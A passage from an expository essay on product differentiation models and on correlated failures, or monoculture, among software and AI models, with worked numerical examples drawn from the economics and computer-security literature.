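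The negative term, t/3, is A's loss from a worse position. A has moved away from the average buyer, so it must accept a smaller share and a lower price than its rival. The positive term, t²/(12μ), is the benefit of softer price competition. When buyers lean toward one firm or the other, fewer of them would switch over a small price difference, so both firms can charge more. Noise reduces this benefit because strong unobserved loyalties already protect margins, leaving less price competition to soften.

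The two terms balance at μ = t/4, so a firm gains by moving away from the centre only when μ is below that level. If prices were fixed, the second term would disappear. A's share would then be 1/2 − th²/(4μ), which is below one half for any h, and both firms would locate at the centre for any positive μ.

Rhee, de Palma and colleagues (1992), in *Restoring the Principle of Minimum Differentiation in Product Positioning*, reached the same general conclusion for firms choosing which attributes to give their products. Similar products are an equilibrium if buyers vary enough in the attributes that firms can't observe, whether prices are fixed or competitive. If buyers vary too little, firms differentiate, as in the older results.

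Just above the threshold of μ = t/4, a test based on small moves misses a profitable large one. At μ = 0.26t, each firm earns 0.26t at the centre, but a firm that jumped to one end of the line would earn 0.261t. By μ = 0.27t the jump is no longer profitable, so t/4 is only slightly too low as a condition for a full equilibrium.

A more important complication is that the centre may not be the only equilibrium. Suppose μ = 0.3t and solve for prices with the firms in various positions:

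| Positions | Margin of each firm | Profit of each firm | Profit of a firm that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 1/2 | 0.60t | 0.30t | 0.29t, by jumping to an end |
| 0 and 1 | 1.07t | 0.54t | 0.46t, by jumping to the centre |

Both arrangements are equilibria, because neither firm gains by moving alone. Each firm earns nearly twice as much when they are at opposite ends, but if they start together, neither can get them there on its own. The same market could therefore have two similar products or two very different ones, depending on how it began, and knowing μ and t exactly would not be enough to predict which.

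At μ = 0.5t the second equilibrium no longer exists, because a firm at one end now gains by moving inward. The order of decisions also matters. Labarthe and Kerzreho find that, under quadratic costs, firms that choose price and position together separate completely only in the limit as noise vanishes. Complete separation survives a good deal of noise if firms choose their positions first.

### What a high μ means

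In this model, a high μ means that buyers see differences between products even when the firms haven't created any along the line. Those differences protect a firm's margin wherever it is on the line, so a high μ gives the firm less reason to build a product visibly unlike its rival's.

Suppose two firms stand at the same point, with μ = 0.5c. On average, buyers value their preferred product about 0.69c more than the other (in general, 2μ ln 2), which is more than the distance cost of travelling two-thirds of the line. Each firm charges a margin of c and has customers who would pay extra to stay, even though the two products are identical in every attribute the firms chose.

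Products can be very different even when μ is low. In the 1979 model, μ is zero and the two firms locate as far apart as they can.

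## 1989 to 1998: products with many attributes, and how many firms survive

If two firms at the same point on the line each keep loyal customers, those customers must care about something the line leaves out. *Demand for Differentiated Products, Discrete Choice Models, and the Characteristics Approach* (Anderson, de Palma and Thisse, 1989) shows how many attributes an ordinary location model needs to produce logit demand. In such a model, buyers have fixed ideal points and choose the product that costs them least in price and distance, with no noise. For n products, the space of attributes needs at least n − 1 dimensions.

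### Where the unseen tastes are

One dimension is too few for each of three products to compete directly with both of the others. Suppose the products are at 0, 1/2 and 1 on a line, at equal prices. A buyer who likes the two outer products equally has an ideal point of 1/2, where the middle product is, and so buys the middle product. If the price of the product at 0 rises slightly, all the buyers it loses switch to the middle product and none to the product at 1. Under logit demand, a price rise for any product sends some buyers to each of the others.

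Now put the products on a plane, with A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1), and a quadratic distance cost t. A buyer whose ideal point is (x, y) saves t(2x − 1) in distance cost by choosing B over A, and t(2y − 1) by choosing C over A. A choice among three products depends only on those two comparisons, and two coordinates are enough to give them any values. To copy a logit buyer with noise terms ε_A, ε_B and ε_C, place the buyer at

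x = 1/2 + μ(ε_B − ε_A)/(2t) and y = 1/2 + μ(ε_C − ε_A)/(2t)

Buyers placed this way choose exactly as logit buyers do, but their choices are not random. They cluster around (1/2, 1/2), which is equally far from all three products, and a lower μ makes the cluster tighter. With μ = 0.1t, half of them have an x between 0.445 and 0.555. When μ is low, many buyers are therefore close to indifferent, so a small price cut wins many of them.

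A fourth product adds a third comparison, so it needs a third dimension. Placing four products at the corners of a square doesn't work, because the territories of opposite corners touch only at the centre point.

Anderson and colleagues also applied their method to other demand formulas, including the probit, in which the noise follows a normal distribution, and the CES, a standard formula for a representative consumer who likes variety. In 1992 the three published a book, *Discrete Choice Theory of Product Differentiation*. Its jacket text, as reproduced by the bookseller Bookbot, presents discrete choice as a framework for studying most existing models of differentiated products. *A Strategic Freight Market Model for Liner Shipping* (2026) still cites the book for its theory of competition between differentiated services.

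On this reading, a high μ means that buyers' ideal points lie far apart in attributes the seller hasn't listed. But ten products need nine such attributes, and each new product adds another, so a logit market never gets crowded. Ten AI models might differ in only three or four ways that buyers care about, and some would then be much closer rivals than others.

### Rivals everywhere, or only next door

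In what Anderson calls local competition, the opposite of the logit's global competition, each product has a few close substitutes and affects the rest only through them. Suppose ten firms are evenly spaced on a circle and one cuts its price slightly. Without choice noise, only its two neighbours lose buyers. In a logit market with ten equal firms, all nine rivals lose buyers in equal numbers.

A line with choice noise falls between these cases. Suppose three equally priced products sit at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, with linear distance cost c, and the left-hand one raises its price slightly. Without noise, all the buyers it loses go to the middle product. About 6 percent of them go to the far product when μ = 0.1c, and about 42 percent do when μ = 0.5c. As μ grows without limit, this share approaches 50 percent, because distance no longer affects which product they choose.

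In *From local to global competition*, Anderson and de Palma (1997) built a framework that contains the circle, logit and CES models as limiting cases. They used it to explain the effects of two centuries of falling transport costs, growing populations and a rising taste for variety.

Researchers can also test which kind of competition a market has. In *Spatial Price Competition*, Pinkse, Slade and Brett estimated how strongly each seller's price responds to each rival's, without assuming the pattern in advance. They found that competition in US wholesale gasoline was highly localised. Location is an obvious measure of closeness between gasoline sellers, but a researcher studying software would first have to find out which attributes make two products close competitors.

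### What happens when someone launches a copy

In the logit formula, the ratio of any two products' shares is

s_i/s_j = exp[(u_i − u_j)/μ]

The ratio depends only on the two products being compared, so a third product entering or leaving the market cannot change it. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It means a new product takes the same proportion of each existing product's buyers, however similar the two products are.

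Suppose A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market, and a fourth firm launches D, a close copy of C that is just as good. The logit formula puts the four shares in the ratio 50:30:20:20, so A falls to 41.7 percent, B to 25 percent and C to 16.7 percent, each losing a sixth of its buyers. D takes more than eight percentage points from A, which is quite unlike it, and just over three from C. One would expect D to split C's old 20 percent with C and take few buyers from A and B.

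The nested logit repairs this by sorting similar products into groups, or nests, and letting part of a buyer's unseen taste apply to a whole nest. *Demand Curvature and Pass-Through in Multiproduct Oligopoly* (2026) gives the standard formula. In the notation used here, and if everyone buys something, it is

s_j = (v_j/V_g) × V_g^(1−σ) / Σ_h V_h^(1−σ), where v_j = exp{u_j/[(1 − σ)μ]}

V_g is the sum of v_j over the products in nest g. The first factor is product j's share of its nest, and the second is the nest's share of the market. The parameter σ is at least 0 and less than 1, and measures how alike buyers find the products within a nest. When σ is 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary logit. As σ approaches 1, the noise within the nest disappears and its products become perfect substitutes.

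With C and D in one nest, and A and B each in a nest of its own, the shares after D's launch are:

| σ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary logit) | 41.7% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 46.2% | 27.7% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| 0.9 | 49.3% | 29.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Approaching 1 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |

*A Strategic Freight Market Model for Liner Shipping* uses nests for a similar purpose. In its model, shipping services compete more closely with each other than with the option of not shipping by sea.

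The nested logit's results depend on which products the researcher groups together before estimation, and the old proportional rule still applies inside each nest. Products can also resemble each other in overlapping ways. An AI model might share its developer with one model and its purpose with a rival's. *The Inverse Product Differentiation Logit Model* (Fosgerau, Monardo and de Palma, 2023) generalises the nested logit so that several characteristics can divide the market at once. It also allows some products to be complements, so that a price cut for one raises sales of another.

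### Different in one attribute, alike in the rest

Firms whose products have several attributes can differ on some and match on others, or differ on all of them. Irmen and Thisse (1998), in *Competition in Multi-characteristics Spaces*, studied two firms that choose positions on any number of attributes and then set prices. Each attribute has a salience coefficient, which measures how much buyers care about a mismatch on it. Irmen and Thisse found that if one attribute's coefficient is large enough, the firms move as far apart as possible on that attribute and choose identical positions on all the others. The paper is subtitled "Hotelling was almost right" because minimum differentiation holds for every attribute but one.

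Two attributes are enough to see why. Spread buyers evenly over a unit square and let w₁ and w₂ be the weights on squared distance in each direction. Put firm A at 0 and firm B at 1 on the first attribute, and at y_A and y_B on the second. A buyer at (a, b) is indifferent when

p_A + w₁a² + w₂(b − y_A)² = p_B + w₁(1 − a)² + w₂(b − y_B)²

Solving for a and averaging over all values of b gives A's share:

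1/2 + {p_B − p_A + w₂[(y_B − 1/2)² − (y_A − 1/2)²]}/(2w₁)

This holds as long as each firm has some buyers at every level of the second attribute, which it will if w₁ is large enough. In the formula, A's share rises as y_A approaches 1/2, wherever B is, and the effect of a price difference, 1/(2w₁), doesn't depend on y_A or y_B. A firm that moves to the middle of the second attribute gains buyers without making anyone more willing to switch over price. So both firms move there, and each charges w₁ and earns w₁/2.

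For example, suppose w₂ is half of w₁ and the firms start in opposite corners of the square. If A moves to the middle on the second attribute, the products become more alike, but A's share rises to 52 percent, its price rises from w₁ to 1.04w₁ and its profit rises from 0.50w₁ to 0.54w₁. Once B makes the same move, both prices return to w₁. Irmen and Thisse argue more generally that prices needn't fall as products become more alike, because a large enough difference on the dominant attribute keeps price competition mild.

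On the first attribute, the firms stay apart for the same reason as in the 1979 model.

*The Max-Min-Min Principle of Product Differentiation* (Ansari, Economides and Steckel, 1996) calculates how dominant one of two attributes must be for separation on it alone to be the only equilibrium. Firms separate only on the first attribute if w₂ is less than 0.406w₁, and only on the second if w₂ is more than 2.46w₁. Between those limits both arrangements are equilibria, so firms could end up separating on the attribute that buyers care about less. With w₂ = 0.6w₁, each would then earn 0.3w₁ instead of 0.5w₁. Ansari and colleagues expect firms to coordinate on the more profitable arrangement, but their model doesn't include a step where this happens. With three attributes there can be three equilibria, each with separation on just one attribute.

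Their example is chocolate ice cream. The brands they looked at had from zero to about 22 grams of fat per 100-gram serving, while nearly all had around 25 grams of carbohydrates or sugar. They also warn that measuring only some attributes can mislead researchers. Someone who recorded only the sugar would conclude that ice cream makers converge, while someone who recorded only the fat would conclude that they specialise. Comparing AI models on a handful of benchmarks could lead to either mistake.

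Irmen and Thisse's dominant attribute protects margins, as do the unseen tastes in the model of Rhee and colleagues, so either one lets firms match each other on everything else. A firm can choose its position on a dominant attribute, but it has no control over unseen tastes.

Whether firms differ on one attribute and match on the rest depends on the model's assumptions. *Differentiation in a Two-Dimensional Market with Endogenous Sequential Entry* (2021) considers firms that enter one after another. They keep as far apart as they can on both attributes when no further firm is expected to enter, but fill the gaps in the market when another might.

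The 1979 model found too much differentiation, but in *Characteristics Design* (2026), firms that differentiate end up closer together than would be best for society. Each firm also has characteristics that no rival can copy, so the extra competition that comes with moving closer deters it less.

### How many firms can cover their costs

So far the number of firms has been given. To find it, let each firm pay a fixed cost F to enter, and let firms keep entering while they can cover it. The market has one unit of buyers, so F is a cost per buyer in the market, in the same units as prices and μ. When n equal firms share a logit market, each earns μ/(n − 1) before paying F. Entry stops when μ/(n − 1) = F, which gives

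n = 1 + μ/F

A planner who wanted the best number of firms would ignore prices, since everyone buys one unit and the price only moves money from buyers to firms. If the noise is taste, variety is worth μ ln n to the average buyer (the log sum for n equal products). The planner maximises μ ln n − nF, and the answer is

n = μ/F

The market therefore has one firm more than the optimum if the number of firms can be fractional. When it must be a whole number, the market has either the optimal number or one too many.

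| μ | F | Firms that survive | Best number | Margin above cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 13 | 13 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 7 | 6 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.03 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | Up to what buyers will pay |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 3 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | Up to what buyers will pay |

Low noise and high fixed costs both reduce the number of firms, but they affect margins differently while at least two firms remain. When noise is low, buyers see little difference between products, so the few surviving firms still charge low margins. High fixed costs let the survivors charge more. In either case, once μ is less than F there is room for only one firm, because a second would earn μ, which wouldn't cover its fixed costs.

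The extra firm does little harm. With μ = 0.25 and F = 0.04, the seventh firm adds 0.0385 to buyers' benefit and costs 0.04. This agrees with *Market Equilibrium and Optimal Product Diversity*, which finds that a logit market with many products ends up close to the social optimum. The conclusion assumes that the noise reflects buyers' tastes. If it reflects their errors instead, equally good products give buyers the same true utility however many there are, so the best number of firms is one and each additional firm wastes F.

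A market can also have too few products. In their 1992 article, Anderson and de Palma found that any excess is negligible in the logit model, but a shortfall can be serious. A shortfall can arise when buyers are free to buy nothing. Suppose μ = 1, F = 0.3, and a product sold at cost is on average no more attractive than buying nothing. A single firm would maximise its profit by charging 1.28 above cost. It would sell to 22 percent of buyers and earn 0.28, which is less than the fixed cost of 0.3, so no firm enters. A planner selling at cost would provide two products, with a benefit of 1.10 and fixed costs of 0.60.

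Anderson explains the balance in terms of two effects that an entrant ignores. The entrant's price doesn't capture all the benefit its product gives buyers, which tends to leave too few firms. The entrant also takes customers from existing firms, which tends to produce too many. In the CES model these effects cancel exactly. In the example just given, most of an entrant's customers would otherwise have bought nothing, so it takes few from existing firms.

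When firms compete only with their neighbours, business stealing dominates and too many firms enter. Suppose n firms are evenly spaced on a circle of length 1, with linear distance cost c and no noise in buyers' choices. Each firm charges c/n above cost and earns c/n² before paying its fixed cost F, so entry continues until n = √(c/F). The average buyer is 1/(4n) from a firm, so a planner would minimise total distance and fixed costs, c/(4n) + nF, by choosing half as many firms. If c is 100 times F, ten firms enter where five would be best, and the total is a quarter higher than necessary.

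An entrant to the circle must fit between two existing firms, and it expects them to cut their prices when it arrives. Existing firms may therefore earn well above F without attracting anyone new, so the same circle could hold many firms making no profit or far fewer making large profits. Anderson adds that firms may rush to claim good positions before the market is big enough to pay for them.

### Whether buyers have strong favourites

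The logit result depends on the Gumbel distribution. In *Oligopolistic Competition and the Optimal Provision of Products*, de Palma, Anderson and Nesterov (1995) considered other distributions of tastes, assuming only that the density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward. The normal, uniform, exponential and Gumbel distributions all qualify. They proved that when each buyer takes one unit, free entry never provides less variety than the optimum, because the last firm's revenue is always at least as large as the benefit the firm adds.

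The size of the difference depends on the distribution. The table compares three distributions with the same standard deviation, 0.3, at a fixed cost of 0.01. L is the scale of the exponential distribution or the width of the uniform one.

| Distribution of tastes | Profit of each of n firms | Benefit added by the nth firm | Firms that survive | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | L/n | L/n | 30 | 30 |
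| Gumbel (logit) | μ/(n − 1) | μ ln[n/(n − 1)] | 24 | 23 |
| Uniform | L/n² | L/[n(n + 1)] | 10 | 9 |

The market comes close to the best number of firms in all three cases, but that number varies by a factor of three between them. With exponential or Gumbel tastes, a few buyers like each product very much, however many products there are, and a firm can survive by selling to them. With uniform tastes, the strength of any buyer's preference is limited, and margins keep shrinking toward zero as firms enter. A forecast of how many AI developers will survive would therefore depend on how many buyers have very strong favourites, as well as on the average amount of noise.

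De Palma and colleagues extended the result to buyers who purchase less when prices rise. They compared the market with a planner who must let firms cover their costs, and again found that the market has at least as many firms as the planner would choose. This standard is easier for the market to meet than the one in the earlier example, where no firm entered. No price would have covered the fixed cost in that example, so this planner would also have provided nothing.

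### Unequal firms and firms with several products

Equal firms are a convenient assumption, and a poor description of most markets. Suppose two firms share a logit market and one has a better product, worth Δ more to every buyer. If r is the weaker firm's share divided by the stronger one's, their best prices imply that the weaker firm earns rμ and the stronger one μ/r, with

Δ/μ = 1/r − r − ln r

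When μ = 0.25 and F = 0.20, equal firms would earn 0.25 each and both would survive. The weaker firm survives only if r is at least 0.8, and r falls below that once its product is worse by about 0.17, or two-thirds of μ. At equal prices, a firm that far behind would still attract about a third of buyers.

A growing market can support more firms if the total fixed cost stays the same, because that cost is spread over more buyers. Doubling the number of buyers would then double μ/F. But Anderson points out that firms may choose to spend more on quality in a larger market, since more buyers will pay for the improvement. Fixed costs then grow with the market, and the number of firms may not. An AI developer's spending on training is largely a cost of this kind. Under purely vertical differentiation, where all buyers agree on which product is better, only a limited number of firms can survive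 even if the fixed cost of entry is tiny.

Most developers also sell a range of models. Anderson and de Palma (2005), in *Market Performance with Multiproduct Firms*, let buyers choose a firm first and then one of its products, as people pick a restaurant before seeing the day's menu. Firms enter, choose how many products to offer and then set prices. Too many firms enter, and each offers too few products. A firm that adds a product becomes more attractive, and its rivals respond by cutting their prices, so each firm keeps its range narrow. This keeps profits higher than they would be with full ranges, which draws in more firms.

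If rivals' prices didn't respond, a firm would choose the right number of products, because it could raise its own prices by exactly the value of the wider choice. When firms choose their product ranges and prices at the same time, each offers the right number of products given the number of firms, but there are still too many firms.

All of these optimum numbers include the value of variety in taste but not the value of a fallback. When μ = 0.05 and F = 0.04, for example, two firms survive, but one would be best by this measure. The second firm adds 0.035 to buyers' benefit and costs 0.04. If having an alternative supplier when the first fails is worth more than about 0.005 to the average buyer, two firms are better than one. That value depends on how often the two firms' models fail together.

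## 2003 to 2024: what happens when similar systems fail together

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that most of the world's computers could fail at once because nearly all of them ran Microsoft Windows. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

### One operating system, one set of flaws

Worms such as Slammer had spread quickly from machine to machine because nearly every machine they reached had the same flaws. A spare computer protects its owner against a random fault, like a broken disk. If the spare runs the same software, it gives no protection against a worm that can reach both. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted governments to stop any operating system from exceeding half of the installed machines in a critical industry. (Their publisher, a trade association, had warned about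 Microsoft's dominance during the company's antitrust case.)

Schneier, one of the seven co-authors, later criticised the argument. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus software and updates. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion it might have reached. Running two systems also takes more expertise than running one, and Schneier thought a single system run by experts was far safer than two run by people who knew less.

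Buyers have good reasons to choose the same software as everyone else, since it makes files easy to exchange and help easy to find. *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, compares the result to a tragedy of the commons, because each user is better off with the common product even though the internet as a whole would be safer with more variety.

Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, turned this into an economic model in which computers that fail together also have to wait for repair together. Suppose a company has ten computers, each fails once a year, and its technician can repair one a day. If the computers fail on different days, the company loses ten computer-days a year. If they all fail on the same day, the first is back after one day and the last after ten, so the company loses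 55 computer-days.

If one department switches to software that fails on a different day, the total falls from 55 to 46. That department saves 4.5 days on average, and the other nine save 4.5 days between them. A department that values compatibility at six days of downtime will therefore keep the common software, although switching would save the company nine. (This leaves out any compatibility that the other nine would lose.)

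*On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* contrasts software diversity with insurance and investment. Spreading investments makes losses steadier but leaves the average loss the same, so it appeals only to people who dislike risk. Varied software also lowers the average loss, so even a firm indifferent to risk should want some of it. But buying from two vendors may not be enough, because different products can contain the same vulnerabilities, as *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* notes.

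### Five models, failing together or apart

The simplest model of joint failure has three quantities: the number of AI models n, the probability q that any one of them fails on a given case, and the error correlation ρ. With probability ρ, all n models share one draw, so they either all fail or all work. Otherwise each model fails or works independently. The probability that all of them fail is

ρq + (1 − ρ)qⁿ

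and the probability that at least one fails is

ρq + (1 − ρ)[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

ρ is the correlation between two models' failures. With n = 2, the first formula gives the probability that both fail. Subtracting q², the probability that both would fail if their failures were independent, leaves ρq(1 − q). Dividing by q(1 − q), the variance of one model's failures, gives ρ.

With five models that each fail on 5 percent of cases:

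| ρ | All five fail | At least three fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003% | 0.12% | 22.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 13.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The average number of failures is the same in every row, at one for every four cases. Correlation only changes how they bunch together.

A hospital that keeps four models as backups for a fifth is in trouble only when all five fail. The chance of that rises from one in 3.2 million when the models fail independently to one in 20 when they always fail together. A hospital that takes a majority vote among the five also does worse as ρ rises.

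Now suppose the hospital gives all five models access to the same patient records, and an attacker needs to trick only one of them into revealing the records. Similarity helps in this case. The last column shows the attacker's chance of success, which is 22.6 percent with five independent models and 5 percent with five identical ones. Schneier made this objection to diversity in computer networks, which an attacker can enter through the weakest component.

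Many users face both dangers. If a user loses D when at least one model fails and a further B when all five fail, the expected loss is D times the last column plus B times the first. Both probabilities are linear in ρ, so the expected loss is always lowest at ρ = 0 or ρ = 1. With these numbers, independent models (ρ = 0) are better if B is more than about 3.5 times D.

Even a little correlation removes most of the protection that a large set of backups seems to offer. At ρ = 0.01, all five models fail in about one case in 2,000, which is 1,600 times as often as if they failed independently. When ρ is high, most of the benefit comes from the second model. At ρ = 0.5, two models both fail in 2.63 percent of cases, and five all fail in 2.50 percent.

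The shared draw is a crude assumption. Models might instead fail together because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each case's difficulty follows a beta distribution (a distribution over probabilities), and the models fail independently given that difficulty. With the same q of 5 percent and ρ of 0.5, all five models then fail in 1.1 percent of cases instead of 2.5 percent. Correlations between pairs of models are therefore only a rough guide to how often a larger group will fail together.

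### The effective number of models

Suppose n models each serve an equal share of users. If their failures were independent, the share of users affected at any moment would have a variance of q(1 − q)/n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The models' combined failures therefore vary as much as those of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent models. Five models with ρ = 0.5 count as 1.67, and ten count as 1.82. However many models there are, the effective number stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

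When developers have unequal market shares, the effective number of developers is, by the same calculation, 1/[H + (1 − H)ρ], where H is market concentration (the sum of the squared shares) and ρ is the correlation between their models' errors. Three developers with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the market have an H of 0.38, so they are equivalent to 2.6 equal developers if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation is 0.5, the effective number falls to 1.4.

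The effective number measures how much the total number of failures varies. Using it in place of n to calculate the chance that every model fails gives the wrong answer. For five models with ρ = 0.5, that substitution gives 0.05 to the power of 1.67, or about 0.7 percent, while the true figure under the shared-draw model is 2.5 percent.

### Two firms and one hiring algorithm

q and ρ are fixed in these formulas, but anyone who chooses a model is choosing both, and may accept more correlation in exchange for accuracy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that two firms can each make this choice sensibly and both end up worse off, even without an attack or other unusual event.

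Each firm wants to hire one person from the same pool of applicants. It can rank them using its own interviewers or an algorithm available to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's interviewers, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

Suppose there are three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. Each firm's interviewers rank the excellent applicant first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and third 20 percent. The algorithm's figures are 70, 15 and 15 percent.

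If both firms use interviewers, the firm that hires first gets the excellent applicant 60 percent of the time and an ordinary applicant 40 percent of the time. If the excellent applicant is still available, the second firm has a 70 percent chance of hiring her, because it ranks her first 60 percent of the time and second, behind the applicant already hired, another 10 percent. Its overall chance of hiring her is therefore 70 percent of 40 percent, or 28 percent. Since the hiring order is random, each firm's chance is the average of 60 and 28 percent, or 44 percent.

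If both use the algorithm, the first firm's chance rises to 70 percent. But the second firm gets the excellent applicant only if the shared list had her in second place, which happens 15 percent of the time. The average is 42.5 percent. The same method gives the other two entries in this table, which shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant:

| | Rival uses interviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
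|---|---|---|
| Firm uses interviewers | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each firm's chance falls from 44 to 42.5 percent. This happens because firms that share a ranking also share its mistakes, whereas with separate interviewers the second firm might spot someone the first firm missed.

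A much better algorithm would make up for this. If the algorithm is equally likely to rank the excellent applicant second or third when it doesn't rank them first, both firms adopt it once it ranks that applicant first more than two-thirds of the time. But adopting it leaves them worse off until that figure reaches 76 percent.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the interviewers are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect, provided the errors in the rankings meet two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on the same list. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking.

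Logit noise doesn't meet the first condition. With Gumbel errors, a ranking is a series of logit choices, each from the applicants who remain. Because of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, once the top applicant has been hired, the second name on the shared list is as good on average as the first choice from a fresh list of equal accuracy. Firms then lose nothing by sharing an algorithm. The same property that makes the logit formula handle copied products badly keeps the harm from copied judgments from showing up in a logit model, so the model is a poor tool for measuring that harm.

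Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated mostly small losses for particular cases. In one case with three applicants and normally distributed errors, sharing the algorithm reduced the total quality of the people hired by about 4 percent. In another, with three firms and four applicants, it reduced each firm's result from about 0.552 to 0.551. They also showed that when bad hires cost more than they produce, the loss can turn a positive total into a negative one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that overall welfare doesn't seem to be in grave danger in that market. It leaves other models of monoculture for later work.

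### Applicants whom every firm rejects

A small fall in average quality may still seriously harm a few people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens to people when every system they deal with fails them, such as applicants whom every employer rejects. It cited the hiring-software company HireVue, which in 2021 counted 700 companies as customers, including over 30 percent of the Fortune 100.

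Their measure is the share of people whom all the systems fail, divided by the share one would expect if the failures were independent. For two models with the same failure rate, this ratio equals

1 + ρ(1 − q)/q

With ρ = 0.5, the ratio is 3 if each model fails 20 percent of people and 10.5 if each fails 5 percent. A high ratio can therefore come from low failure rates as well as from strong correlation, so comparisons are easiest to interpret when the failure rates are similar.

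Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of sharing data by training models for different prediction tasks, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. They used either the same people's records for every task or separate records from the same source. Sharing the records generally raised the ratio, with some exceptions. Error rates were almost identical in both versions, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by group could miss people whom every model fails.

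The results for shared base models were mixed. In one experiment, the researchers trained image classifiers on photographs of celebrities, either from scratch or starting from CLIP, a general-purpose image model. The classifiers trained from scratch failed the same people more often than those based on CLIP did, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch all picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training data protected the others. In language experiments, failures overlapped most when the researchers left the shared base model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it.

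A shared base model is therefore a reason to check for correlated errors, but it doesn't prove they exist. These models are also small and old by current standards, and later studies have measured error correlations among commercial language models directly.

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, questioned whether shared algorithms leave more people with nothing. If 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs, 500 of them will go without a job whether or not the employers use the same algorithm. Sharing an algorithm changes which applicants miss out and which jobs the others get.

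In their model, firms all want the same applicants but see only a noisy score for each, and applicants differ in which firms they prefer. If the firms share an algorithm, they all see the same score, so anyone above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and takes their favourite. If each firm has its own score, an applicant may get an offer only from their tenth choice. So on average, successful applicants get jobs they like more when firms share an algorithm.

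Some applicants are still worse off with a shared score. A strong applicant whose shared score is unluckily low gets no offers, but would almost certainly get at least one if many firms scored applicants separately. Firms are worse off too, because separate scores sort applicants better. Suppose Alice is a better applicant than Bob, but a single noisy score ranks Bob higher 25 percent of the time. If the errors follow a uniform distribution and 25 firms score each of them separately, the chance that Bob's best score beats Alice's best is below 1 in 5,000. Since an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff to get a job, the better applicants get hired even though no single firm can reliably identify them.

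Firms gain this advantage only if very large errors are rare enough, and with Gumbel errors they are again too common. The highest of 25 Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by a constant, and the cutoff rises by the same amount. Firms with separate scores would then hire no better people than firms that share one.

With separate scores, people also gain by applying to more places, which costs money. In US college admissions for 2021–22, applicants who submitted at least 15 applications through the Common App were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school, according to figures that Peng and Garg cite.

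Their reply to the worry about universal rejection works because the number of jobs is fixed, so when one applicant is rejected, another gets the offer. But in medicine, if every available model recommends the wrong dose for a patient, no other patient gets a better dose as a result. The backup formula is the right one for such cases, and correlation adds to the harm.

### Users who lose by giving the same answer

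Competition among the people who use AI can also push them toward different models. For example, two companies that use AI to write advertisements each gain less from a good idea if both publish it. Raghavan modelled this situation in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024).

Each user asks an AI tool for an answer, and each possible answer has a value. Users who give the same answer split its value, and in versions with stronger competition each gets even less. Users of the same tool can make its answers more or less random, but they can't change how it ranks them.

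Take two users and two possible answers, worth 3 and 2. If both always gave the better answer, they would earn 1.5 each, and either could earn 2 by switching. So they mix. Let p be the probability that each gives the better answer. In equilibrium, both answers must be worth the same to a user, given the chance that the other user has picked the same one:

3(1 − p/2) = 2[1 − (1 − p)/2]

The solution is p = 0.8. The expected total value of the distinct answers given is 3[1 − (1 − p)²] + 2(1 − p²), which is highest at p = 0.6.

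| Number of users | Probability of the better answer, in equilibrium | Best probability for total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Raghavan proved two general results that this example illustrates. Answers become more varied as the number of users grows, or as the penalty for matching a rival gets stronger. But they are never more varied than would be best, because a user who picks the popular answer ignores the loss this causes to others who picked it. Even so, total value in equilibrium is always at least half of the maximum, and in the two-user example it is 3.6 out of a possible 3.8.

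When users can also choose between tools, the most accurate one isn't always the best choice. Raghavan tested this with Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and begins with a given letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Most of the tests used a milder rule, under which players with the same answer split the point. Playing alone, Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, gave a valid answer 92 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Microsoft's Phi-3.5. But in simulated games with more players, most of them did better by choosing Phi-3.5, because it had more valid answers beyond its first choice. When Llama's answers became more varied, many of the additional ones were wrong.

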